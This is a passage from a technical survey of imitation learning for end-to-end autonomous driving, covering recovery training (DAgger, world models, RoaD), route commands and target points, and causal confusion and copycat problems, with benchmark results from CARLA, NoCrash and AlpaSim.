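Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and it outperformed earlier methods. In a real car, the human would have to turn a steering wheel that has no effect while the learner drives. People steer by watching what their last movement did and adjusting, so without that feedback their labels become less reliable. The learner would also have to make its mistakes on a real road. Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *RoaD* that repeated expert labeling remains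 impractical for driving.

In a simulator, a program can replace the human teacher. This privileged teacher has access to the simulator's true state, including the exact position of every car, and labels situations for a student that has only camera images. *OPTED* (2026) trains the teacher without rendering any images, which avoids the most computationally demanding part of simulation. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a camera-based student may be unable to reliably imitate a teacher that has too much information. For example, if the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student's images show no reason to brake.

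### Training inside a world model

comma.ai already uses a version of this approach in a product, a device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. The company's open-source driving software, openpilot, has more than 20,000 users, according to the technical summary *comma.ai openpilot*. The company's *openpilot 0.11* describes a version released in March 2026 whose driving policy was trained entirely on video and plans generated by a world model. A world model is a network that predicts what the cameras will show next from recent camera images and a driving action. comma.ai's has two billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, or nearly five years.

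Training starts from a recorded scene. The policy then drives in video generated by the world model while the software adds disturbances such as steering errors, delays and slopes. The world model also receives images from later in the recording, which show where the human driver ended up. It predicts actions that would bring the simulated car there from its current position, and the policy trains to reproduce those actions. This method closely resembles DAgger, with the world model as both the simulator and the expert, and requires no reward function.

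Earlier versions of openpilot trained on recorded images that a program had transformed to a new viewpoint, much as in DAVE-2. The program could simulate only small departures from the recorded speed, so the policy had few examples of speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed and did not do so reliably on highways. Policies also learned to exploit flaws in the transformed images.

comma.ai reports that the new policy is better at settling on a suitable speed from different starting speeds on an empty highway. It also reports that users of the test version now prefer the mode in which the network controls speed. This is evidence that drivers like the result, but it does not measure how often they have to take over. The company expects a policy that is smaller than its simulator not to exploit the simulator's flaws. Even if that holds, a wrong action predicted by the world model would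 still become a training label.

### Fine-tuning on the policy's own drives

Another approach retrains a finished policy on its own drives in a simulator, using recorded human driving as a guide. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024) introduced it for simulated traffic. At each step, the program carries out whichever of the policy's K most likely actions ends closest to the human's recorded position. It then trains the policy on the action that would lead back toward the recording. To calculate that action, the program must predict exactly how the car will respond, which is rarely possible with an end-to-end policy and a separate controller.

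Garcia-Cobo and colleagues removed this requirement. In RoaD, the policy generates several trajectories, the simulator follows the one closest to the human's path, and the policy trains on the resulting drive as if it were a demonstration. If none is close enough, RoaD blends the closest with the human's path. The team tested RoaD in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded drives in 3D and renders camera images from wherever the simulated car goes. In scenes the policy had not trained on, the driving score rose by 41 percent and collisions fell by 54 percent.

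RoaD needs neither a reward nor an expert available to query, but it works only near the recorded path and treats safe alternatives to the human's choice as errors. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) drops the guidance, letting the policy drift freely and training it to return to the recorded path, but the recording becomes less useful the further the car drifts. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) cautions that some situations a policy reaches are harder to recover from than others, and that the corrections can be noisy.

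Current systems combine several of these methods. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot to follow a route and placed third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim driving challenge. Their training data includes 70,000 human-driven frames seen from shifted and rotated positions, as in DAVE-2. They also penalize trajectories that pass within 0.3 meters of a road edge or another road user, much like ChauffeurNet's added losses. The largest part of the data comes from DAgger. The policy drives in simulation, and a privileged teacher with a map draws a path from the car's current position back to its route. The path takes two to three seconds, close to the two seconds NVIDIA chose in 2016. If the car is more than five meters or 60 degrees off, the teacher gives no label.

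On 433 test scenes, the average score rose from 0.377 for the original openpilot to 0.907, out of a maximum of 1. Only part of this gain came from learning to recover. The original had no route input, and training on human recordings alone had already cut the number of scenes scoring zero from 247 to 91. Training on the policy's own drives cut it to about 35, but when the team left out the teacher's corrections, the policy performed close to its earlier level. Gao and colleagues used the same 433 scenes to choose their design, so the score is somewhat optimistic, but the challenge ranking came from a separate, private test.

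The other cars in these scenes replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the policy. The teacher mainly corrected steering and never told the policy to slow down. To brake for a car ahead, the system still relied on openpilot's original estimate of that car's position and speed, together with hand-written rules. When the team removed the speed limit based on this estimate, the number of zero-score scenes rose from 35 to 103, mostly because the car ran into the vehicle in front.

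## Giving the network a route to follow

A policy that can keep a car on the road still needs a route to follow. The 1988 ALVINN swung back and forth at forks because its network could output two very different directions at once, one for each branch. Pomerleau hoped to add a map eventually so that the system could plan whole trips.

### Why averaging fails at a fork

ALVINN could at least represent both branches, because each steering direction had its own output. A network with a single steering output does worse if it trains on squared error. Suppose that steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and that at a certain fork half the recorded drivers steer −0.5 and the other half +0.5. If the network outputs y, its average loss is:

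½(y + 0.5)² + ½(y − 0.5)² = y² + 0.25

The average squared error is lowest at y = 0, which sends the car straight ahead between the two roads, although no driver did that. Steering into either road would give an error of 0.5, twice as high. Recording more drivers doesn't help, because the error is lowest at the average of the recorded actions. If 70 percent of drivers go left, the best output is −0.2, which still leads to neither road.

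Other losses avoid the average but don't solve the problem. With the absolute difference as the loss, the best output in the 70 percent case is −0.5, so the car would take the left road every time. A network could also learn both directions and pick one at random. Codevilla and colleagues pointed out in their work on conditional imitation learning that such a car would wander the streets even if it made every turn perfectly, because the passenger couldn't direct it.

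### Adding a command

At an intersection, the driver's action depends on the intended destination as well as on the observation. Codevilla and colleagues represent this hidden state as h and write the action as:

aᵢ = E(oᵢ, hᵢ)

The policy has no access to h, but it can receive a command c that contains the relevant part of it. The training objective becomes:

minimize over θ: Σᵢ loss(F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

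The only change from ordinary behavior cloning is that the network F receives cᵢ as well as oᵢ. At the fork, the best output is then −0.5 for examples with a "left" command and +0.5 for those with a "right" command, so the network no longer averages the two.

The four commands were to follow the road, or to turn left, go straight or turn right at the next intersection. During recording, the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel once the intended turn became clear, much as drivers use turn signals. When the policy drove, a route planner supplied the commands. The commands did not specify where the intersection was or how sharply to turn, so the network still had to infer both from the camera image.

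Codevilla and colleagues tried two ways of connecting the command to the network. In the simpler design, the command is one more input. Separate parts of the network process the image, the car's speed and the command, and a final part combines the results into steering and acceleration. But this design doesn't force the network to use the command. On most stretches of road, the right action is the same whatever the next turn will be, so the network can reach a fairly low loss while barely using the command.

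In the branched design, the network processes the image and speed as before, but then has a separate set of output layers for each command:

F(i, m, cᵏ) = Aᵏ(J(i, m))

Here i is the image, m is the measured speed, J is the shared part of the network, and Aᵏ is the branch for command k. The command selects the branch that produces the action. When the command is "left," only the left-turn branch is used, and during training only examples of left turns adjust that branch. Ordinary driving contains far more road following than turning, so the team put equal numbers of examples of each command into every training batch. The drawback is that every new command needs its own branch.

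### Results in simulation and on a truck

The team compared these designs on the one-fifth-scale truck and in the same two CARLA towns as before, only one of which supplied training data. In each town, the car attempted 50 trips of at least a kilometer, and a trip succeeded if the car reached its destination in time. The team counted collisions and lane departures separately. The truck's route had 14 intersections.

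| Network | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town | Truck: missed turns | Truck: interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command selects a branch | 88% | 64% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Command as an input | 78% | 52% | 11% | 2.33 |
| Branches, without altered image colors and noise | 80% | 0% | 73% | 39 |
| Branches, with fewer layers | 46% | 14% | not tested | not tested |
| Direction of the destination instead of a command | 24% | 30% | not tested | not tested |

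A network with no route information completed 20 percent of the trips in the training town and about a quarter in the new one, so giving a network the direction of the destination barely helped. The network that received this direction eventually left the road to head straight for the goal. Its input gave the exact direction at every moment, but it did not learn to convert that into a series of turns.

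The third row shows how much the results depended on varying the appearance of the training images. The program randomly changed their brightness, contrast and tone, blurred them, added noise and blacked out small rectangles. Without these changes, the network failed every trip in the new town, and the team stopped the truck test after a single run to avoid breaking the truck. Most of the truck's training data came from sunny days and the tests took place under clouds, so even a change in the light was a serious obstacle.

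The number of completed trips is also only a partial measure of performance. In the training town, the branched network drove an average of 2.34 kilometers between infractions, compared with 5.76 for the network without a route. The latter could take the easiest road at each intersection, while the branched network had to turn as instructed.

*Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (Wang, Ścibior and Wood, 2019) repeated the comparison and found that the released code for the branched network contained hand-written rules that smoothed its turns and kept the car from stopping. With these rules, the network completed 84 percent of trips in the training town and 61 percent in the new one. Without them, it completed 73 and 54 percent. Some of the original result therefore came from the rules, but the branches still had a clear advantage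 over a network with the command as an input, which completed 56 and 32 percent. Wang and colleagues also trained a probabilistic model of the command and the action together, which completed 88 and 71 percent without branches or extra rules.

#### When the command is wrong

A network that reliably follows commands will also follow bad ones. When Wang and colleagues told the car to turn on a straight stretch of road, every network described so far drove off the road. When they told it to stay in its lane at a T-shaped intersection, the car drove into the barrier at the end. In the training town, the success rate of the branched network with rules fell from 84 to 19 percent when a random 10 percent of the commands were replaced with others.

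To fix this, they separated the command the car receives from the one it carries out, and trained a network to infer the command to carry out from the scene and the command received. They needed no new recordings, because a program made altered copies of the existing ones. For each moment of ordinary road following, it added copies in which the car received a command to turn or go straight but still followed the road. For each turn, it added a copy in which the command was missing but the car turned anyway. With 10 percent of the commands wrong, the resulting policy completed 83 percent of trips in the training town and 65 percent in the new one. The copies did not include a command to turn left where the only road goes right, and the simulated streets had no traffic.

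### Traffic and chance

Commands solved the problem of choosing a road, but a car also has to drive safely among other traffic. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, tested driving in traffic with a new CARLA benchmark called NoCrash. The older benchmark counted a trip as successful if the car arrived, even if it hit something on the way. In NoCrash, any collision above a set force ends the trip as a failure. The policy drives the same 25 trips on empty streets, in regular traffic and in dense traffic, both in the training town and in a new one, with some types of weather reserved for testing.

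Their network, CILRS, kept the branched design but used a much deeper image network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They added an output that predicted the car's speed to counter the inertia problem, in which a stopped car fails to start again. They trained CILRS on ten hours of driving by a privileged teacher.

| Traffic | CILRS, training conditions | CILRS, new town and weather | 2017 branched network, new town and weather |
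|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97% | 90% | 24% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% | 13% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% | 2% |

CILRS was a large improvement over the earlier network, but its success rate in the new town and weather fell from 90 percent on empty streets to 24 percent in dense traffic, where about 37 percent of its trips ended in a collision with a vehicle and 14 percent with a pedestrian. Even in the town and weather it was trained on, its success rate fell from 97 percent on empty streets to 42 percent in dense traffic.

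The 90 percent figure also overstates how well CILRS drove. In the new town with the *training* weather, which should have been easier, it completed only 66 percent of the trips on empty streets. NoCrash also didn't end a trip when the car ran a red light. On the empty streets of the new town in new weather, 64 percent of the lights CILRS drove through were red.

Codevilla and colleagues then retrained the network on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Of two networks trained this way, one applied the throttle harder and rear-ended other cars more often. The other completed more trips in dense traffic but often stopped for no reason and ran out of time. Over 12 training runs, the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42 percent. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet reduced the variation from 23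 to 4 percent on empty streets, but only from 42 to 38 percent in dense traffic.

These differences are as large as many of the gains reported for new methods. When each method is trained only once, one can therefore easily score higher just because of a lucky seed. The average NoCrash scores do not show this variation because they come from repeating only the test, not the training.

### Target points

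Many later CARLA policies receive a target point, a position on the intended route, instead of a command. These points lie in the center of the lane, about 30 meters apart on average. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) investigated why such policies did so well by comparing two versions of TransFuser, a network that combines camera images with lidar (laser distance measurements). One version received commands and the other target points. In towns absent from the training data, the version with commands completed 56 percent of a route's length on average, and the version with target points completed 84 percent. The version with commands took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 meters from its lane 0.86 times per kilometer, while the other never did.

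Better knowledge of the route explains only part of this. The policies had trained on fixed recordings, without shifted images or any other training in how to recover, and should have drifted off course on routes of about 1.5 kilometers. When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane, the planned path led toward the nearest target point, even though the situation was unlike anything in the training data. Because the driver in the recordings always passes through the target points, a network can reduce its loss by aiming at them. This brings the car back to the center of the lane every 30 meters or so. A car pointing one degree off its lane drifts only about half a meter in that distance, so it will usually reach the next point before it leaves the lane.

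The target points therefore help the policy recover from its errors, even though the training data lacks examples of recovery. They also make it depend on an accurate map and on knowing its own position, even if it takes no map as input. In CARLA the target points are mapped accurately, but Jaeger and colleagues point out that this may not hold on real roads.

Aiming at the target point works badly when it is far away. If the point lies beyond a bend, the straight line to it cuts the corner, and Jaeger and colleagues recorded two networks driving into the opposite lane this way. One was TransFuser, which also outputs a map of the road. The map was quite accurate at that moment, so the network had detected the bend, but its planned path did not follow it.

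Jaeger and colleagues suspected a step in which the network averaged its image information over all locations before planning. Averaging preserves the presence of a bend but largely discards its location, while the network receives the target point as exact coordinates. They replaced this step with a transformer decoder, which lets the planner use information from particular locations. The share of the route completed rose from 84 to 93 percent, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometer. Adding shifted and rotated images, as NVIDIA had done for DAVE-2, reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometer.

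### What the expert can see and the learner cannot

A better network did not remove the bias. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) traced part of it to a mismatch between the route information given to the learner and to its privileged teacher. The teacher plans with the complete route, while the learner receives a single point on it. If that point is in the next lane, the learner can't tell from it when to change lanes, and heading straight for it is an easy shortcut.

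The teacher may also react to things the learner's cameras do not show, or pass close to another car because it knows that car's exact speed. Nguyen and colleagues removed objects from the teacher's input if the learner's cameras could not detect them. They also made the teacher slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming cars when turning.

They then trained a successor to Jaeger and colleagues' network on the same amount of data from the new teacher. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. A car that completes 90 percent of a route with a factor of 0.5 scores 45. On Longest6, a set of 36 routes of about two kilometers each, the learner's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. The teacher drove no better than before, but its driving was easier to imitate from sensor data.

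Two failures remained, even in clear weather with little traffic. The planned path became incoherent when the target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout. The car also steered sharply toward target points in the next lane, despite other traffic, and toward those inside obstacles.

The existing design fed the target point into a small final stage that adjusted the path after the rest of the network had processed the scene. Nguyen and colleagues removed this stage and supplied the point together with the information about the scene, which raised the score from 34.1 to 40.7. They then gave the network the previous, current and next target points. This raised the score only to 42.1, a gain within the variation between training runs. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 much shorter routes, the gain from 87.3 to 89.3 was clearer.

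As the car relied less on the points, it strayed from its route more often. Steering toward them had made it cut corners, but had also brought it back to the route. This supports Jaeger and colleagues' account, so a policy without this shortcut has to learn to recover in some other way.

With more training data and sensors, the final network, TFv6, scored 62 on Longest6 and 95 on Bench2Drive, against about 73 and 97 for its teacher. But both benchmarks use towns from the training data. On routes averaging 12 kilometers in a large town it had not trained on, TFv6 scored 4.0 on a version of the driving score adjusted for long routes, compared with 58.5 for the rule-based expert on which the team had based its teacher. Adding that town to the training data raised TFv6's score only to 14.7, so better route information may not be enough for long trips.

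### How current research systems receive their route

Commands and target points are both still in use, and TFv6 receives both. The policy in *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* receives only a command and needs no satellite positioning. The network converts each patch of the camera images into a list of numbers and adds a numerical code for the command to each list. The command can therefore affect how the network processes the whole scene, without separate branches.

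The same policy avoids averaging by generating several candidate actions from random starting values and carrying out the one closest, on average, to the others. If three candidates steer −0.50, −0.45 and +0.50, the policy chooses −0.45 rather than their average, −0.15. This rule raised the driving score on Bench2Drive from 70.1, with a single random candidate, to 77.9.

KE:SAI's policy from November 2026 can receive target points 40, 60 and 80 meters ahead, but it can also drive without them. The planner first learns to drive from the camera images and the car's speed alone. The training program adds the target points only in the last stage, and even then it withholds most of them. Before that stage, the planner has no indication of the route when a recording reaches a fork, so it trains with a method that can learn several paths and choose one. According to KE:SAI, ordinary regression would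 instead produce a path between the lanes.

Each recording of an intersection shows only the route the human driver took. In Wang's DriveZero, the planner learns from a teacher that takes a driving goal as input. Engineers can change that goal, so one recorded approach to an intersection can provide examples of turning left, turning right and driving straight on.

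## Preventing the network from copying misleading cues

A policy that steers toward target points relies on a cue that accompanies good driving and is easier to use than the view of the road. Recorded driving contains other such cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can reach a low error by braking whenever the light is on. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car does not stop for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were covered during training, the network would have to learn to react to the pedestrian.

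This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on a cue that accompanies the driver's action but does not cause it. It differs from overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training examples and does worse on recordings it has not trained on. The brake light accompanies braking in those recordings too, so a confused policy still does well on them. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical pattern as low open-loop error followed by poor driving.

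Causal confusion also differs from distribution shift, although the two occur together. Distribution shift is a change in the situations the policy encounters, while causal confusion is the policy's reliance on a misleading cue. The brake-light policy would do no harm as long as a human drove. Once the policy drives, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer indicates a pedestrian, even if the car stays in its lane.

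One could test whether the light causes braking by switching it on and off by hand and watching the driver, who would not react. A recording contains no such experiment, and inferring causes from recordings generally requires further assumptions.

### The red light

Suppose a car waits 60 seconds at a red light while a camera records ten frames per second. The driver brakes in the first 599 frames and accelerates in the 600th, when the light has turned green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right in 599 of the 600 frames, or 99.8 percent, and is right again once the driver is accelerating. But when this policy controls the car, it repeats its own previous action, so it never stops braking, even after the light turns green.

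The training loss can even favor this policy over a much better one. A policy that responds to the light half a second later than the driver would cross the intersection without trouble, yet it gets five frames wrong, while the repeating policy gets only one wrong. At 20 frames per second, the slower policy would get ten frames wrong and the repeating policy still only one.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem and proposed that it arises when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the policy can recover the previous action from its input. Driving usually meets both conditions. The network can infer the previous action without a record of the pedals, because two successive images show how the car is moving, and a measured speed of zero suggests that the driver was braking. In a stopped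 car, the copycat problem becomes the inertia problem, which Codevilla and colleagues tried to counter in CILRS.

### Early precautions

ALVINN's training guarded against such a shortcut in 1988, long before the problem had a name. The network received the road's relative brightness in the previous image as an input and had to output the relative brightness in the current one. The two values almost always matched, so the network could have copied the input without using the image. Pomerleau therefore set this input to random values early in training and supplied the true value only after the network had learned to determine the brightness from the image. The true value then helped the network find the right direction.

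DAVE's team gave the network single frames so that it could not infer the truck's current rate of turn. LeCun and colleagues expected that with this information, the truck "would simply turn in circles." Several successive frames would have helped the network pick out nearby obstacles, because the view of them changes as the truck moves, but the team did not report testing this approach.

### When more information makes driving worse

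De Haan and colleagues cited an experiment in which Dequan Wang and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks of the same design received overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions. The network with this history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 compared with 0.99. But it drove worse, averaging 2.9 interventions and 6.5 collisions, compared with 1.3 and 3.4 for the other network, although both counts varied widely.

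To isolate the cause, de Haan and colleagues deliberately added a misleading cue to simple control tasks and video games. In the Atari game Pong, for example, they printed a small symbol for the player's previous action onto each image. They then trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the cue. The networks with the cue had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, and in Pong they had less error than the networks without it. But when the networks had to act, those with the cue either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or never caught up.

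Wen and colleagues tested whether policies would copy past actions even when no misleading cue had been added to their input. They used six simulated robots that had to walk, run or reach for a target, and gave each policy the robot's joint positions at the current and previous moments. To measure copying, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction network's squared error was eight times lower on the policy's actions than on the expert's, so the policy was repeating itself far more than the expert did. Policies that were more predictable relative to their expert tended to perform worse. Some policies for a two-legged running robot never moved from their resting position, much like a car that stays stopped at a green light.

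The second set of joint positions still helped in five of the six tasks, because it contained information about how fast the robot was moving. Leaving out past observations, as DAVE's team did, therefore also removes useful information.

### Inertia in simulated traffic

Codevilla and colleagues measured the inertia problem in their NoCrash tests of CILRS. They counted a trip as lost to inertia if it timed out after the car had stood still for at least eight seconds with no throttle applied. They trained versions of the model on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of trips lost to inertia rose with the amount of data.

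The effect depended strongly on the test conditions. On the empty streets of a new town in new weather, timeouts rose from 4 percent of trips after training on 10 hours of data to 42 percent after training on 100 hours. In the training town, timeouts stayed at about 2 percent, and in the new town with familiar weather they fell from 13 to 8 percent. Not every timeout is due to inertia, but the increase in timeouts accounts for the whole drop in the success rate in the new town with new weather, from about 91 to 55 percent.

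Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety in the data. All 100 hours came from a town with 2.9 kilometers of road, where the privileged teacher drove at a constant 35 km/h on straight stretches. More hours added many more frames in which the car continued what it was doing, but comparatively few new situations that gave it a reason to start or stop. The smaller network from 2017 learned little beyond standing still at traffic lights when the team trained it on the new data.

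### Hiding or removing the cue

ChauffeurNet was trained with the car's past motion hidden in half of the examples, so it had to learn to drive without this cue but could still use it when available. This method takes almost no extra work, but an engineer has to know which input is misleading. Past motion was easy to remove in ChauffeurNet because it was a separate input. When Wen and colleagues hid the previous joint positions at random, the policies did worse than ordinary behavior cloning on most of their tasks. They suggest that the method suits a cue confined to one known input better than one spread across a whole observation.

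De Haan and colleagues tried to identify the misleading inputs automatically. Suppose an observation X consists of n separate factors, such as the position of the ball in Pong or the printed symbol. A mask G is a list of n ones and zeros that determines which factors the policy can use. They trained one network to act under every possible mask:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The operator ⊙ multiplies each factor by its mask value, one or zero, so a zero hides the factor. During training, the program chose a random mask for each example. Afterward, the policy played the game under different masks, and the program recorded the total score for each. If policies that used the symbol scored badly, the program learned to hide the symbol.

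Each additional factor doubles the number of masks, so 30 factors give more than a billion. The program therefore used a model in which each factor raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, which left only about 30 amounts to estimate. On two simple control tasks, it found the true causes after a few dozen trial runs. In Pong and one of the other two Atari games, it recovered all the performance lost because of the symbol.

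Using the method for driving requires a score for each trial drive, which brings back the problem of defining good driving. It also requires running trial policies that will make mistakes. In addition, the method depends on separating a camera image into independent factors. De Haan and colleagues did this with a network that compressed each Atari image into 30 or 50 numbers, but a street scene is far more complex. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid both scores and expert queries by choosing the state in which the system starts, but they tested this only on balancing a pole and moving a simple robot arm.

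*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami et al., 2021) applied the idea to simulated traffic. The method compressed a top-down picture of the scene into 128 numbers and kept only those whose past values improved the prediction of the car's speed. Two numbers passed this test, and a small network used them to set the speed while an existing imitation policy planned the path. In CARLA, inertia failures fell by more than 75 percent and collisions by more than 30 percent compared with earlier methods. Because the test measures prediction, it identifies true causes only if the 128 numbers capture everything that influences the car's speed.

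Samsami and colleagues also point out that a policy can reduce inertia just by using more throttle, which makes collisions more likely. They therefore added the inertia and collision rates together. Measuring only how often the car starts again could miss an increase in collisions.

### Making the image more informative

CILRS kept the measured speed as an input but was also trained to predict that speed from the camera image. To do this, the image layers have to detect things that correlate with speed, such as free space ahead, a bend or the state of a traffic light. The part of the network that controls the pedals can use the same information, so it depends less on the speed input.

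This remedy needs no new recordings or expert, since every recording already includes the speed. In the new town and weather, it raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to start again after stopping. The additional output encourages the network to use the image but doesn't prevent it from also using the speed.

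### Removing the previous action with an adversary

Wen and colleagues instead trained the network to discard the misleading information. In their policy, an encoder E converts the recent observations into a list of numbers e, and a second part, F, converts e into an action. A third network, the adversary D, is trained to recover the previous action from e. The encoder is trained to improve F's output while increasing D's error.

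If the encoder removed everything about the previous action, it would also remove most of what F needs. At the red light, the previous action and the right one are the same in 599 of 600 frames. Wen and colleagues therefore told the adversary the correct current action, a_t, before it guessed the previous one, a_{t−1}:

minimize over E and F, maximize over D: loss(F(e), a_t) − α · loss(D(e, a_t), a_{t−1})

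The number α sets the weight of the adversary's error. In most frames, D can predict from the driver's current braking that the driver was braking before, so removing this information from e doesn't increase D's error. In the frame where the driver sets off, D would wrongly predict that the driver had already been accelerating, unless e contained information to the contrary. Training therefore pushes the encoder to remove exactly the information that a copying policy needs. The full method also penalizes the total amount of information in e.

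The table gives the total reward, averaged over five training runs, for three of the six robots. In DAgger, the method from the earlier section on recovery, an expert labels situations the learner reaches.

| Method | Hopping robot | Two-legged walker | Two-legged runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Current and previous observation | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Previous observation hidden at random | 223 | 283 | 406 |
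| Adversary | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 expert labels | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert labels | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

Giving the adversary the correct action raised the hopping robot's reward from 322 to 1,086. The method also made the policy score worse in an open-loop test. A version without the information penalty had more than ten times the prediction error of ordinary behavior cloning on the hopping robot's held-out demonstrations, but it earned more than twice the reward. Choosing between them by prediction error would therefore have selected behavior cloning.

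The policies in these tests received joint positions, not images. Wen and colleagues report that the improvement with image inputs was not yet significant, so the results do not show that an adversary would fix a camera-based driving policy. Training three networks against one another also adds settings to tune.

### Changing which frames count

Engineers can also give more weight to the frames in which the driver's action changes. If the frame where the driver sets off counts 600 times as much as any other, the policy that repeats the last action gets half of the total weight wrong, and training no longer favors it. Pomerleau's buffer had a related effect on long straights, since it discarded images that the network already handled well. However, heavily weighted frames magnify any noise in the recording. A driver who was looking at a phone when the light changed would set off late, and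 the policy would learn that delay with 600 times the usual weight. The method also cannot supply situations that the recordings lack.

Expert labels can discourage a policy from simply repeating its previous action. Suppose such a policy waits at a red light and then stands still for 60 seconds after the light turns green. Under DAgger, an expert labels all 600 of these frames "accelerate," although the policy's previous action in each was to brake. In the original recording, repeating the previous action was wrong in only one of 600 frames. In the combined data it is wrong in 601 of 1,200, so training strongly penalizes it.

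In the table, the walker and the runner performed nearly as well as their experts with 1,000 expert labels. De Haan and colleagues asked the expert only about situations where their masked policies disagreed most, and so used far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one simple control task and tens of thousands on the hopping robot. The same approach failed on Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert was a poor guide to the score. On real roads, expert queries of either kind face the same obstacles that make DAgger impractical.

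### Adding the tempting inputs last

KE:SAI's November 2026 recipe addresses copying and target-point bias through the order of training. Its 68-million-parameter policy receives an image from the front camera, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points. KE:SAI identifies speed as a shortcut when the car is moving as well as when it is stopped. In ordinary driving, the current speed predicts most of the car's motion over the next few seconds, so a policy can learn to maintain that speed and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down.

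Training has three stages, each starting from the weights of the previous one:

| Stage | What the network learns | Speed | Target points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | To map the road and locate other road users | No | No |
| Midtraining | To plan a path from the scene | Yes | No |
| Posttraining | To follow a route as well, with the image layers frozen | Yes | Occasionally |

The planner receives the speed only after the image layers have learned to detect the things it should react to. Pomerleau did something similar in 1988, when he gave ALVINN the input it might rely on too heavily only after it had learned to drive without it. In the last stage, the program drops each of the three target points with a probability of 91 percent. All three are therefore missing in about 75 percent of the examples (0.91³), and the planner must then plan from the images and the speed alone. It can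 still use the points to choose a branch at a fork, but it cannot depend on them.

With the same amount of computation, training without target points first and adding them later worked better than supplying them from the start. KE:SAI's experiments also support the dropout, the earlier camera image, and the planning method that can choose one of several paths instead of averaging them. DAVE's team chose to use a single frame, but KE:SAI adds the image from one second earlier because a single image shows no motion, leaving the planner with only the car's own speed as a clue to how the scene is changing. Two images still reveal the car's own motion, so the network could in principle learn to copy the driver's last action, the shortcut that DAVE's team feared. Unlike DAVE, KE:SAI first trains the image layers on perception, where that shortcut doesn't help.

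KE:SAI's policy was trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, about 1,650 of them from the Physical AI AV dataset. Training took less than a day on one computer with eight graphics processors. In the AlpaSim simulator, the policy scored higher than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1 had trained on about 44 times as many hours. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) reports that the policy's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes and that KE:SAI helps organize the public competition in that simulator. But KE:SAI published its code, its trained networks and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failures, so others can check the result.

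### Whether more data is enough

Adding more recordings of the same kind does not remove the incentive to copy the last action. A thousand waits at red lights contain 599,000 frames in which repeating the last action is right and 1,000 in which it is wrong, the same proportion as in a single wait. More data and a larger network can still help correct the remaining errors, because once a network has learned to repeat the last action, it can reduce its loss further only by learning the exceptions, which requires using the state of the light.

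There is some evidence that this happens. With 100 hours of data instead of 10, the share of traffic lights that CILRS crossed on red fell from 47 to 27 percent in the training town but rose from 64 to 78 percent in the new town and weather. A plausible explanation is that the network learned to recognize the lights only as they looked in training and relied on its own speed elsewhere. The initial weights also mattered. Without pretraining on photographs, CILRS reached its highest success rates with 100 hours, although inertia failures still became more common. In some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, enough extra demonstrations made up for the misleading cue.

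The CILRS experiments used one small simulated town, so they provide little evidence about a fleet that records millions of varied drives. A varied dataset contains more moments in which the cue doesn't predict the right action, such as a car setting off from a standstill for many different reasons. Those moments, rather than the total hours of driving, should determine whether the network still benefits from copying the cue. KE:SAI's lead over Alpamayo 1 is consistent with this, but the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of copying.

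Andreas Geiger presented related evidence in two lectures in September 2026, summarized in KE:SAI's *Talks*. On CARLA routes with unfamiliar objects and situations, leading policies repeated memorized maneuvers around obstacles and ignored new kinds of obstacles. In separate experiments, reinforcement learning in reconstructed dangerous scenes, where the usual response fails, reduced collisions by 45 percent, the same improvement as pretraining on 14 times as much data.

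## Adding perception and prediction outputs to the driving network

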